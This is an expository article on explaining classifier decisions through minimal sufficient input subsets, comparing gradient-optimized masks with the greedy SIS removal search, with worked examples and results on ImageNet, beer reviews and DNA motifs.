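# Finding minimal sufficient input subsets by discrete search, compared with gradient-optimized masks

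## What a minimal sufficient subset of the input is

In machine learning, a minimal sufficient subset is a small part of an input that is enough, on its own, for a model to reach the decision it reached on the whole input. The model is usually a classifier, a function that takes a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table and returns one class from a fixed list. Training sets a modern classifier's behaviour by adjusting millions of internal numbers or more, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it classified a particular photograph as "ladybug". A sufficient subset partly explains the decision by identifying a few pixels that make the classifier return "ladybug" without the rest of the picture.

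Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) give a toy example in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*. A classifier reads a string of eight bits and outputs 1 if the string contains three zeros in a row. It outputs 1 for the string 01000010, and the zeros in the third, fourth and fifth positions guarantee that output whatever the other five bits are. Those three positions form a sufficient subset, and so do the fourth, fifth and sixth.

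The more familiar way to explain a prediction is to score each part of the input by its contribution. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) objects that people often find such scores hard to interpret, whereas a subset directly shows what is enough to justify the prediction. Others can also test a subset against the model. But the subset may not make sense to the person reading it. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) computes such subsets for photographs but does not claim that they are easier to interpret than other explanations, since a model uses whatever cues reduce its error, whether or not humans can recognise them.

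From here on, a feature is a unit of the input that the search keeps or removes as a whole. Whoever runs the search chooses the unit, which may be a pixel, a word or a table column. *MiSS* (2026), a method for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, divides each cloud into parts and treats each part as a feature. Let the input x have n features, let S be a set of them, and let T be the rest.

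### Three rules for the other features

A classifier built for n features needs n values, so a test of S has to fill in values for the features in T. The meaning of "enough on its own" depends on what those values are. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts earlier methods into three families by how they fill in T.

The simplest rule fixes one replacement value per feature in advance, such as zero or the average over the data. These values make up the baseline, b. The set S has baseline sufficiency if

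f(x_S, b_T) = f(x),

where (x_S, b_T) is the input that takes its features in S from x and its features in T from b. One run of the model settles the question. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, use the average as their baseline, on the ground that an average input should not lead to any noteworthy decision. Some language models come with a natural candidate, a special mask token that stands for a missing word during their early training.

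A second rule replaces the single baseline with random draws. Choose a distribution D and a threshold δ, keep the features in S at their observed values, and draw those in T from D given those values. The set S has probabilistic sufficiency at level δ if

Pr[ f(x_S, z_T) = f(x) ] ≥ δ,

where z_T stands for the random draw. Wäldchen and colleagues draw every free bit uniformly. A close relative of this rule tracks the model's score instead of its final class: Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, take half the squared change in the score, average it over the draws, and call the result the distortion of S. For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 the two measures carry the same information, because the distortion is then half the probability that the output changes.

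The strictest rule allows no exceptions. The set S has robust sufficiency over a region R if

f(x_S, z_T) = f(x) for every z in R.

The region may be the whole input domain or a neighbourhood of x in which no free feature moves by more than a perturbation radius ε. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the neighbourhood version as more feasible. The check is easy for a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) describes setting every feature in T to its least favourable value and seeing whether the sum still clears the threshold. For a neural network, the check requires a verifier, a program that proves the decision is constant over the region, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

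Robust sufficiency over the whole domain implies the other two, because a subset that preserves the decision under every replacement also preserves it under any baseline, and under random draws with probability 1. The implication fails when replacements are limited to a radius ε around the input. An all-black baseline may lie far outside a small neighbourhood of a bright photograph, so a subset that is sufficient everywhere in the neighbourhood can still fail with that baseline. If ε is small enough, the decision may not change anywhere in the region, and then the empty set is robustly sufficient and every feature counts as irrelevant. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) note this extreme case in *FAME*. The size of a robust subset therefore means little unless ε is also given.

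"The same decision" can also be defined in more than one way. The definitions of Bassan, Eliav and Gur require only that the top class stay the same, however low the model's confidence in it. In one example from Kelly and Chockler, the image classifier ResNet50 labels a photograph "washbasin" with confidence 0.6, and their sufficient subset keeps that label with confidence 0.04. Carter and colleagues instead count the decision as unchanged only if the model's score is at least a threshold τ. With τ at 0.5, the washbasin subset would not be sufficient.

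### Three grades of minimality

The full set of features is sufficient under every rule, since keeping everything changes nothing, so a useful subset must also be small. Researchers use three standards of smallness. A sufficient subset is single-removal minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. It is subset-minimal if no smaller set contained in it is sufficient. It is a minimum if no sufficient subset of the input has fewer features. Every minimum is subset-minimal, and every subset-minimal set is single-removal minimal.

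The first two standards coincide under the robust rule but can differ under the others. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a tree that outputs 0 when exactly two of its three binary features equal 1, and 1 otherwise. For the input 111, the output is 1. Suppose a subset is sufficient if fixing its features keeps that output with probability at least 5/8 when the others are drawn uniformly. Fixing all three features makes the output certain. If any one is freed, only one of the two possible completions gives 1, so the probability drops to 1/2 and the full set is single-removal minimal. But if all three are freed, five of the eight possible inputs give 1, so the empty set is also sufficient.

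An empty subset is an odd but legitimate answer. It means the baseline alone produces the decision, so nothing in this particular input is needed to reach it. In this case, Kelly and Chockler report the empty set as the explanation, while the method of Carter and colleagues returns no subset.

An input can have more than one minimum sufficient subset. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, describe a model that takes two integers and returns 1 unless both are zero or negative. For the input (3, 2), either integer on its own guarantees an output of 1, so there are two minimum subsets of one feature each.

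The word "minimal" causes confusion in this literature because researchers use it for different standards. Boumazouza and colleagues use it for single-removal minimality, and Arenas and colleagues use it for subset-minimality. Carter and colleagues aim to find a subset with the fewest possible features and write subset-minimality into their formal criteria, but they prove single-removal minimality for the algorithm they run. Anyone comparing the sizes of two published explanations has to check first which standard each one meets.

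### An example with four features

Let a classifier take four binary features and output 1 when

(x1 and x2) or (x4 and not x3).

The input is 1111, with output 1, and the baseline is 0000, with output 0. For each of the 16 subsets, the table shows whether it is sufficient under the baseline rule, the probability that the output stays 1 when the other features are drawn uniformly, and whether it is robustly sufficient over all 16 possible inputs. Features 1 and 2 play the same role, so some rows cover two subsets.

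| Features kept | Baseline sufficiency | Probability of output 1 | Robust sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 7/16 | no |
| {1}, {2} | no | 5/8 | no |
| {3} | no | 1/4 | no |
| {4} | yes | 5/8 | no |
| {1,2} | yes | 1 | yes |
| {1,3}, {2,3} | no | 1/2 | no |
| {1,4}, {2,4} | yes | 3/4 | no |
| {3,4} | no | 1/4 | no |
| {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} | yes | 1 | yes |
| {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} | no | 1/2 | no |
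| {1,2,3,4} | yes | 1 | yes |

Under the baseline rule, seven subsets are sufficient. Two of them, {4} and {1,2}, are subset-minimal, and {4} is the minimum. A search that ended at {1,2} would have found a subset-minimal answer twice the size of the minimum.

Under the robust rule, only the four subsets that contain both features 1 and 2 are sufficient, and {1,2} is the only subset-minimal one. The input 0011 rules out {4} because feature 4 keeps its value but the output is 0.

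Under the probabilistic rule, the minimum subsets depend on the threshold δ. Fixing {1}, {2} or {4} keeps the decision with probability 5/8, so all three are minimum subsets at δ = 5/8. At δ = 3/4, the minimum subsets are {1,2}, {1,4} and {2,4}. Above 3/4, only {1,2} remains, the same result as under the robust rule.

The smallest sufficient subset under the baseline rule is {4}, even though feature 4 plays no part in the original decision. In the actual input x3 = 1, which makes the second half of the formula false whatever x4 is, so the output on 1111 comes entirely from x1 and x2. Changing either of them to 0 changes the output, but changing x4 to 0 does not. The subset {4} passes the test because the baseline sets x3 to 0, which lets x4 make the second half true. With 0010 as the baseline instead of 0000, {4} fails and {1,2} is again the only subset-minimal answer.

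Writers on causation use the term preemption for cases like this, where two routes lead to the same outcome and only one of them is active. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrate it with an invented bank that checks only men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. It would have rejected a man for the same credit score, but it never checked hers, so her score played no role in the decision. Feature 4 is like Alice's credit score. {4} is still a sufficient subset as Carter and colleagues define it, because feature 4 would lead the model to the same decision if it were the only information available. But baseline sufficiency alone does not show what produced the output on 1111.

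In the table, adding feature 3 to {4} destroys baseline sufficiency and cuts the probability from 5/8 to 1/4, although feature 3 comes from the same input. This also happens with image classifiers. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that ResNet50 labels "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft" (a young newt), although ResNet50 labels the whole photograph "ladybug". A sufficiency rule is monotone if a sufficient subset always stays sufficient when features are added. The robust rule is monotone, but the other two generally are not. Some methods, including *MiSS*, nevertheless assume monotonicity.

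### Too many subsets to try

An input with n features has 2^n subsets. With four features there are sixteen, few enough to list in a table. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features and about 10^236 subsets, of which some 2.4 trillion contain exactly five pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues point to a second difficulty, which is that testing even one candidate exactly can be very hard under the probabilistic rule.

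Researchers have responded in three ways. Carter and colleagues remove features greedily, at each step masking the feature whose removal lowers the model's score least. Ignatiev and colleagues also go through the features one at a time, but remove one only after an automated reasoner proves that doing so cannot change the decision. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, and later Macdonald and colleagues, replace the yes-or-no choice with a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel and adjust all the weights together by gradient descent. The three groups disagree about what should replace the missing features, how close to the minimum an answer has to be and how much computing that is worth, what to do when many subsets are valid, and whether a very small subset reveals anything about the model.

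## The case for masks found by gradient descent

Keeping or removing a pixel is an all-or-nothing choice, and a list of such choices has no slope for a search to follow. The weights of Fong and Vedaldi supply one. A weight of 1 keeps a pixel, a weight of 0 replaces it, and a weight of 0.5 mixes the two evenly. If pixel i has weight m_i and replacement value b_i, the model receives

x̃_i = m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) b_i

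at every pixel. A small change in a weight now makes a small change in the model's score, and the slope of the score shows which weights to raise and which to lower. A set of weights found in this way is a gradient mask.

The same paper describes two searches. One looks for the smallest region whose deletion destroys the prediction, and the other for the smallest region that preserves it. Only the preservation search looks for a sufficient subset. Let s(x̃) be the model's score for the class it chose on the full image. The search picks the weights that maximize

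s(x̃) − λ Σ m_i − β Σ |m_i − m_j|^p,

where the second sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels. The size penalty, with strength λ, charges for every pixel kept. The smoothness penalty, with strength β, charges for differences between neighbours, so it favours a few solid patches over scattered dots. Fong and Vedaldi set p to 3 and wrote the smoothness penalty only into their deletion search, which also produced most of their published results. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, write out the preservation objective with both penalties.

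Each step of the search first mixes the image with its replacement according to the current weights and runs the model on the result. Backpropagation, the backward calculation used to train neural networks, then gives the slope of the score with respect to every pixel of the mixture at once. For example, if a grey pixel has brightness 0.9, its replacement has 0.5, and its weight is 0.6, the model receives 0.74. If the slope of the score at that pixel is 0.5, the slope with respect to the weight is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2. With λ = 0.05, the net slope is 0.15, and a step of size 0.1 raises the weight to 0.615. Another pixel with the same values but a score slope of 0.05 has a net slope of 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, so its weight falls to 0.597. If the two pixels are neighbours, the smoothness penalty pulls their weights towards each other. All the weights change in the same step, and the next step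 starts from the new mixture.

Computing the gradient repeatedly matters because a single gradient can mislead. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the same for every image, so it cannot show what mattered in a particular image. Fong and Vedaldi recompute the gradient after every step, so the search can account for pixels that matter only in combination.

### Fixing the area

The objective adds up a score, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. Changing λ or β gives a different mask, and nothing in the formula says which mask is better. Fong and colleagues remove this choice by fixing the area in advance. For a fraction a of the image, let m_a be the mask of that area, within a family of smooth masks, that gives the highest score. They then look for

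a* = the smallest a at which the score with m_a reaches a target s₀.

They call the resulting mask an extremal perturbation.

To hold the mask's area fixed, the method sorts the mask's weights and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, in the proportion that matches the chosen area. A heavy penalty on the difference, which doubles twice during the run, pushes the mask to that area and its weights towards 0 or 1. To make the mask smooth, the method builds it from a coarser mask, spreading each coarse value over a small disc.

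In their main experiments, Fong and colleagues used the image classifier VGG16 and mask areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. The target was the classifier's score on the untouched photograph. For a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image was enough to score higher than the whole image.

If the search were exact, an extremal perturbation would show that one mask reaches the target and that every smaller mask in the family fails. The second conclusion requires the true maximum at every area, and gradient descent does not guarantee finding it at any of them. With six areas, an answer of 20% means only that descent found a mask that reached the target at 20% and found none that did at 10% or 5%.

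The same authors report that in 98.45% of validation photographs from ImageNet (a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes), the score never fell as the area grew towards a*. This does not make the sufficiency rule monotone, because they optimize each mask separately and a larger mask need not contain a smaller one. The test is also easy to pass because it compares only masks smaller than a*. With those six areas, an image that reaches its target at 5% or 10% has fewer than two masks to compare, so it passes automatically.

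### Why the number of steps stays small

Optimizing a mask by gradient descent takes far fewer runs of the model than removing pixels one at a time. Fong and Vedaldi took 300 gradient steps per image. Fong and colleagues took 1,600 for each mask area, or 9,600 for six areas. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so trying to remove each one once takes 50,176 runs. The greedy search of Carter and colleagues tries every remaining pixel before each removal, which takes about 1.26 billion runs if it continues to the last pixel. A later variant, Batched Gradient SIS, uses gradients to remove many pixels at a time.

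The difference arises because a removal test gives information about only one pixel, while a backward pass gives a slope for every pixel and takes as much compute as a few ordinary runs. Doubling the number of pixels doubles the number of removal tests in a sweep, but it only makes each backward pass longer.

Published settings fit this account. Fong and Vedaldi's mask has only 784 adjustable weights, in a 28 by 28 grid that they enlarge to cover the image. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, adjust about 3.2 million weights, also in 300 steps. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, adjust one weight for each of 50,176 pixels, in 2,000 steps by default.

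A step can require several runs of the model. For their benchmark, Trędowicz and colleagues used 500 steps with four random backgrounds per step and three separate masks, or 6,000 forward and backward passes per image. Cutting the 500 steps to 50 reduced the time from 49.4 to 4.9 seconds per image. It also raised the average probability of the original class from 73.1% to 79.6% when they kept only the 10% of pixels with the highest weights. They explain that longer runs make the mask sparser, so fewer pixels have a useful ranking. No theorem guarantees that 50 steps, or 2,000, will be enough for a given model, so the researcher chooses the number and checks the result.

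### A contour with thirteen parameters

Adjusting fewer numbers also limits the search. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) replaces the pixel mask with a single closed outline. The outline is defined by its centre (two numbers), its average radius (one) and K waves that push the edge in or out as it goes round (two each), which makes 2K + 3 numbers. The paper uses K = 5, so the method adjusts 13 numbers, while a full mask has tens of thousands.

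Pixels well inside the outline get a weight near 1, and those well outside get a weight near 0. The edge starts very soft, so even distant pixels influence the search, and it sharpens as the search proceeds. The final mask is nearly binary, and rounding it changes little.

The objective tests more than sufficiency. Karimzadeh and colleagues compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model computes before its final classification. They reward an outline if the embedding stays similar when only the inside is kept, and also if it changes when the inside is blurred away. They penalize area and jagged edges. An outline can still grow beyond what is enough for the class, because blurring a larger region changes the embedding more.

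The search settles after about 1,000 steps. On ten images, it averaged 8.6 seconds per image, slower than the 6.08 seconds for the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues, despite having far fewer parameters. From nine different starting points on one image, it ended around the same object.

To measure accuracy, Karimzadeh and colleagues computed how much of each mask fell inside the object as people had marked it, on 100 photographs from ImageNet and 100 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

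| Model and photographs | Extremal Contours | Smooth masks of Fong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.9% | 80.6% |
| DINO, ImageNet | 81.4% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 60.2% | 51.4% |
| DINO, COCO | 65.2% | 53.8% |

DINO is an image model trained without labels. The contours did better in three of the four comparisons, though the confidence intervals overlap in all four. These comparisons measure agreement with people, but a model may rely on something outside the object. Faithfulness tracks how the model's prediction changes when highlighted regions are removed. For DINO on ImageNet, the main results give a faithfulness correlation of 0.045. The appendix gives −0.033 for the same quantity, with an interval that includes zero, so the paper's claim of a positive correlation is not secure.

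The outline also limits the shapes the method can find. A straight line from the centre to any point inside the region must stay within the region, which rules out holes and deep notches, and the outline fits long thin objects badly. The region usually includes pixels that the model does not need.

### What descent guarantees

Fong and Vedaldi describe their procedure as a local search. At best, it reaches weights that no small change can improve, and a much better mask may exist elsewhere. The four-feature classifier from the previous section shows how this happens. Its input is 1111, its baseline is 0000, and it outputs 1 when (x1 and x2) or (x4 and not x3). A smooth score that agrees with it whenever every weight is 0 or 1 is

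s(m) = 1 − (1 − m1 m2)(1 − m4(1 − m3)).

Suppose the size penalty is 0.1 per unit of weight and all four weights start at 1, as they do in the masks of Fong and colleagues. Features 1 and 2 guarantee the output, so the score's slopes with respect to m3 and m4 are zero, and the penalty pushes both weights down to 0. Lowering m1 or m2 would reduce the score far more than the penalty, so they stay at 1 and the search ends at {1,2}. If all four weights start at 0 instead, only m4 has a positive slope, and the search ends at {4}. Both are local optima, but only {4} is the smallest sufficient subset.

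Real searches also vary from run to run. Trędowicz and colleagues ran theirs with five random seeds on the classifier ViT-S/16 and thresholded the masks at 0.5. On average, two masks shared 62% of the pixels that either one kept.

Even a perfect solution to the relaxed problem may not give a good subset, because each weight must still be converted into a choice to keep or drop the feature. Suppose three features each add 0.4 to a score that must reach 0.6, and the cost is the sum of the weights. Any weights that add up to 1.5 reach the target at the lowest cost, since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. Descent from equal starting values ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the cutoff keeps weights of 0.5 and above, all three features stay and the score is 1.2. If it keeps only weights above 0.5, none stay and the score is 0. Any two features would have been enough, with a score of 0.8.

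Exact ties like this are unlikely in a photograph, but intermediate weights can cause the same problem. A half-blurred pixel is a different input from a sharp or fully blurred one, so a soft mask and its rounded version can get different scores. Fong and Vedaldi tested rounding on 5,000 ImageNet photographs by blurring their finished deletion masks further and cutting them at a range of thresholds. The rounded masks still suppressed the class score quickly, whether the replacement was blur, noise or a constant colour. This is good evidence that the masks mark influential regions on average, but it does not show that a rounded preservation mask keeps the decision on any particular image.

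Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, deal with rounding during the search. They train a small network to produce the mask and add a penalty of m − m² for each mask weight m, which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5. They also round the mask before passing it to the classifier, so the classifier's output is based on the binary mask. They calculate the slopes as if the rounding had not happened, which makes the slopes approximate. The penalty alone would not solve the three-feature example, because its slope is zero at 0.5. The paper shows masks that keep about 5% of the pixels for a dog and 2% for an otter while preserving ResNet-18's label, but these are single examples, not averages.

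A simpler repair is to rank the features by weight and add them back one at a time until the model makes its original decision again. In the three-feature case this gives two features, whichever way the tie is broken. The method takes some extra model runs, but the resulting subset is known to be sufficient because it has been tested. It may not be the smallest sufficient subset, or even single-removal minimal.

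### Artifacts and the price of smoothness

A more serious criticism is that descent can use a mask's thousands of free weights to draw a pattern that fools the model and has little to do with the evidence in the image. Fong and Vedaldi raised this problem themselves. In one photograph, a deletion mask should have removed a pole but instead drew sharp shapes in the sky, which lowered the score just as well. Kolek and colleagues show the same fault in a preservation mask, where the weights formed an artificial barn in a photograph of a barn when there was no smoothness constraint.

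Defenders of gradient masks reply that a mask can form such patterns only if it can vary at a fine scale. Fong and Vedaldi therefore use a coarse grid, penalize roughness, and shift the mask by a few random pixels at each step so that it cannot depend on exact alignment. The 2019 method also fixes the mask's area, which pushes weights towards 0 or 1 and leaves fewer intermediate values that could form these patterns.

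Kolek and colleagues tested this reply on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet18. They counted the edges that appear in the masked image but not in the original, and divided by the number of edges in the original. Smooth masks scored close to zero and unconstrained masks scored extremely high. The result supports the reply, but it does not measure how often the unconstrained masks fooled the classifier, because any mask that keeps scattered pixels creates new edges, whether or not the classifier responds to them.

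However, if the smallest sufficient subset consists of scattered pixels, a search restricted to smooth masks cannot find it, and "smallest" then means only the smallest among solid patches. Whether the model really uses those scattered pixels is disputed. Smooth masks also keep irrelevant detail that lies close to relevant detail. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, Kolek and colleagues found that a smooth mask could not separate the instrument from the child. Fong and Vedaldi report that their own masks worked poorly on very small objects, which they blame on the two penalties.

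Kolek and colleagues avoid the smoothness penalty by putting the weights on shearlets, small oriented wave patterns that add up to the image. They prove that, for an idealized continuous image, weakening shearlets cannot create a new edge. Their masks isolate the harp. But each explanation took 54 seconds, compared with 12 for a smooth mask, and the result is a selection of wave patterns rather than a subset of pixels.

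Trędowicz and colleagues keep the pixels and drop the smoothness penalty. They replace the removed parts with a blend of blur and distorted copies of the same photograph, and randomly crop, rotate and recolour the mixture at every step so that fragile patterns do not survive. The masks depend on the model to some degree. On a photograph of a sundae, the mask for "ice cream" covered the white scoop and the mask for "chocolate sauce" covered the brown drizzle. When the researchers randomized the model's parameters, the new masks shared almost no pixels with the old ones.

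They also compared their masks with the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues by keeping the top 10% of pixels and filling the gaps by interpolation from those pixels. On the classifier ViT-B/16, the average probability of the original class was 74.2% with their masks and 23.7% with the smooth ones. The test favours scattered pixels, because interpolation can rebuild much of the picture from them, so this gap doesn't by itself show that smoothness makes masks much worse. On the smaller ViT-S/16, keeping a random 10% of the pixels gave a probability of 51.6%, close to the 58.8% with their masks, while keeping a solid box in the centre gave only 13.5%.

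## The case for removing features one at a time

The method of Carter and colleagues tests only inputs in which each feature has either its observed value or its baseline value. It therefore produces a subset directly, whereas a gradient mask produces weights that must be converted into one. The method also treats the model as a black box, needing only a score for the decision.

A subset found this way is called a sufficient input subset (SIS). The search uses three procedures and applies only to inputs whose score reaches the threshold τ with all features in place.

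BackSelect removes features one at a time. In each round, it separately sets each remaining feature to its baseline and records the model's score, then removes the feature whose removal leaves the highest score. It repeats this until no features remain and outputs the features in order of removal. Features that count against the decision tend to go early, because removing them raises the score.

FindSIS starts with every feature at its baseline and restores features one at a time, in the reverse of the order they were removed. It runs the model after each step and stops when the score reaches τ. The restored features are the SIS.

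SIScollection runs the other two procedures on the whole input, then masks the SIS they find. As long as the remaining features still reach τ, it searches them for another SIS. The resulting SIS-collection is a list of subsets that share no features. Read literally, the published pseudocode leaves out the last subset found, but this is evidently a mistake, because the text and the propositions include it.

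Carter and colleagues remove features instead of adding them because features can matter in combination. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when two particular features are both present, and 0 otherwise. Adding just one of them to the baseline changes nothing, so a greedy search that adds features cannot tell them from irrelevant ones. Removing either one from the full input drops the output to 0, so BackSelect keeps both until the irrelevant features are gone.

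### Why removal continues below the threshold

BackSelect keeps removing features after the score drops below τ, even though stopping there would save time, because the score sometimes recovers. Suppose τ is 0.7 and a model has three features. The score is 0.9 with all three features, 0.6 with features 2 and 3, and 0.5 with either other pair. Feature 2 scores 0.8 alone, while features 1 and 3 each score 0.3 alone. BackSelect removes feature 1 first, and the score falls to 0.6. A search that stopped here would keep all three features. The full search then removes feature 3, the score rises to 0.8, and FindSIS returns {2}.

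Carter and colleagues show the same pattern for a handwritten 9. The score fell below 0.7 partway through removal and later rose back above it. Stopping at the first drop would have given a subset with a score of 0.700, while the full search found a smaller one scoring 0.704. In their beer-review experiments, the score typically stayed high until only a few words were left and then fell steadily, so stopping early would have mattered less.

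### The four-feature example

The classifier from the first section outputs 1 when (x1 and x2) or (x4 and not x3). The input is 1111 and the baseline is 0000. The score is the output itself, and τ = 1. Several removals tie, and here the search breaks ties by removing feature 3 if it is among the tied features, and otherwise the one with the lowest number. The table shows the score after each possible removal.

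| Search | Features left | Without 1 | Without 2 | Without 3 | Without 4 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | {1,2,3,4} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| First | {1,2,4} | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| First | {2,4} | – | 1 | – | 0 | 2 |
| First | {4} | – | – | – | 0 | 4 |
| Second | {1,2,3} | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 3 |
| Second | {1,2} | 0 | 0 | – | – | 1 |
| Second | {2} | – | 0 | – | – | 2 |

After the first search, FindSIS restores feature 4 and the output is already 1, so the first SIS is {4}. SIScollection then masks feature 4. The remaining features still give an output of 1, so it searches again. FindSIS restores feature 2, which gives 0, and then feature 1, which gives 1, so the second SIS is {1,2}. The only remaining feature, 3, gives 0 on its own, so SIScollection stops with the collection {4}, {1,2}.

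These are the two subset-minimal answers under the baseline rule, though a different tie rule can return only {1,2}. The search finds {4} because it removes feature 3 first, and feature 4 can produce the output once feature 3 is gone.

### What the search guarantees

Carter and colleagues state in the first of their two propositions that every SIS is single-removal minimal and is the smallest sufficient set that BackSelect passed through to reach it.

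To prove it, let P_j be the set that remained when BackSelect had j features left, and write f(P) for the score when the features in P keep their observed values and the others take their baselines. FindSIS restores features in the reverse order of their removal, so it tests P_0, P_1, P_2 and so on. It stops at the first set that reaches τ. Call that set P_m. The set before it failed, so f(P_{m−1}) < τ. BackSelect got from P_m to P_{m−1} by removing the feature whose loss left the highest score. Every feature i in P_m therefore satisfies

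f(P_m without i) ≤ f(P_{m−1}) < τ.

The first claim holds because removing any single feature makes the subset insufficient. The second holds because FindSIS tested every smaller subset on the path and none was sufficient.

A search that stopped at the first drop below τ would also end at a single-removal minimal set, because every possible removal fails at that point. The advantage of the full search is that it also supports the second claim. In the three-feature example, {1,2,3} and {2} are both single-removal minimal, but only the full search finds {2}. Neither claim guarantees that the SIS is the smallest sufficient subset, because the path contains only n + 1 of the 2^n subsets and a smaller sufficient one may lie off it.

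Because of the stopping rule, any features left out of the SIS-collection together score below τ (Proposition 2). Carter and colleagues conclude that the values responsible for the decision must lie inside the collection and that no further SIS exists outside it. This conclusion is too strong for a model that is not monotone. If the search on the four-feature classifier had found {1,2} first, it would have stopped there, because features 3 and 4 together give 0, and it would have missed {4}, which is sufficient on its own.

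The search provably returns the natural answer for some simple models, including those whose score rises with a weighted sum of the features. Suppose four features contribute 5, 3, 2 and −1 relative to the baseline, and the decision needs a total of at least 4. BackSelect removes the −1 first, then the 2, the 3 and the 5. The first SIS is the feature worth 5, and the second contains the features worth 3 and 2. In such a model, the first SIS always has the fewest features possible, because no other set of the same size has a higher total.

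The other cases resemble logical OR and AND. Suppose separate groups of features each produce a score, and each group reaches τ only when it is complete. If the model outputs the highest of these scores, the search returns every group as its own SIS, starting with the strongest. If it outputs the lowest, every group is needed, so the search returns one SIS containing them all. This result does not cover the four-feature classifier, even though it looks like an OR of {1,2} and {3,4}, because the observed value of feature 3 blocks the second group.

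### Tests on beer reviews

Carter and colleagues compared their method with three ways of ranking features by importance. Integrated gradients adds up the slope of the score along a straight path from the baseline to the input. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input and ranks features by the linear model's weights. Single-feature masking measures how far the score falls when only one feature is missing.

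They turned each ranking into subsets in two ways. To compare at equal length, they kept as many top-ranked features as the SIS contained and checked the score. To compare at equal sufficiency, they ran FindSIS on the ranking, adding features until the score reached τ, and compared the resulting subset's length with that of the SIS.

The first models were recurrent neural networks, which read a text word by word. Carter and colleagues trained them on 70,000 to 80,000 beer reviews to predict ratings for aroma, appearance and palate on a scale from 0 to 1. They treated each word as a feature and searched for subsets in 994 other reviews, counting a prediction as strongly positive at 0.85 or above and strongly negative at 0.45 or below.

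The subsets from the other rankings often fell well short of the threshold when limited to the same length, and they had to be longer to be equally sufficient. The table gives the median length as a percentage of the review, with the longest in brackets.

| Ranking | Aroma | Appearance | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 3.9 (17.3) | 2.6 (10.6) | 2.4 (13.7) |
| Single-feature masking | 5.1 (18.3) | 3.0 (14.9) | 2.8 (11.8) |
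| LIME | 7.2 (84.0) | 3.7 (98.2) | 3.0 (57.0) |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7 (89.7) | 3.7 (89.3) | 3.2 (56.1) |

All the differences from SIS are statistically significant, but the gap between SIS and single-feature masking is small. For appearance and palate, it is 0.4 percentage points.

Single-feature masking can underrate words that overlap in meaning. If a reviewer calls a smell both "amazing" and "wonderful", removing either word may barely change the score, so both rank low. BackSelect removes one of them and then measures how much the score depends on the other. The aroma results fit this explanation. Masking a typical SIS word on its own lowered the score by 0.0112, compared with 0.0209 for a typical word chosen by single-feature masking, yet fewer SIS words were enough.

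The comparison with the other two rankings is less fair. Integrated gradients gives 100 numbers per word, one for each coordinate of the word's internal representation. Carter and colleagues added up their absolute values, which discards the sign, so a word that counts strongly against the decision ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it. LIME deleted words from the text, while the sufficiency test replaced them with an average word. FindSIS guarantees single-removal minimality only when it works from BackSelect's list. With any other ranking, only the last feature added is certain to be needed. A final pass to drop unneeded words might have shortened the subsets from the other two rankings, but the comparison did not include one.

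People had also marked the sentences about each aspect in these reviews. When the aroma model received only the marked sentences, its score barely changed for some reviews (from 0.900 to 0.903 in one) and fell substantially for others (from 0.928 to 0.624 in one). The SIS tended to match the marked sentences more closely when those sentences better preserved the score (correlation 0.49). A mismatch between an SIS and the marked sentences may therefore mean that the model relied on different words, rather than that the search failed.

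### Tests on DNA and handwritten digits

Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA at short characteristic patterns called motifs. Biologists have measured many of these motifs, so researchers can check a subset against evidence that doesn't come from the model. Carter and colleagues used 422 datasets, one per transcription factor, each with its own convolutional network, which detects local patterns. Each input was a sequence of 101 DNA bases, and each base was a feature. They searched the sequences with the top 10% of predicted binding scores and usually found one SIS in each.

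They aligned each subset with the known motif and measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each base kept outside the motif adds log 4 (about 1.39) to the total, and leaving out a base the motif requires also increases it. The SIS matched the motifs better than the subsets from the other rankings did (p ≤ 0.00001 in every comparison). The search does not favour neighbouring bases, but for a factor they examined in detail, the subsets formed two groups of short, mostly unbroken sequences, each matching part of the motif.

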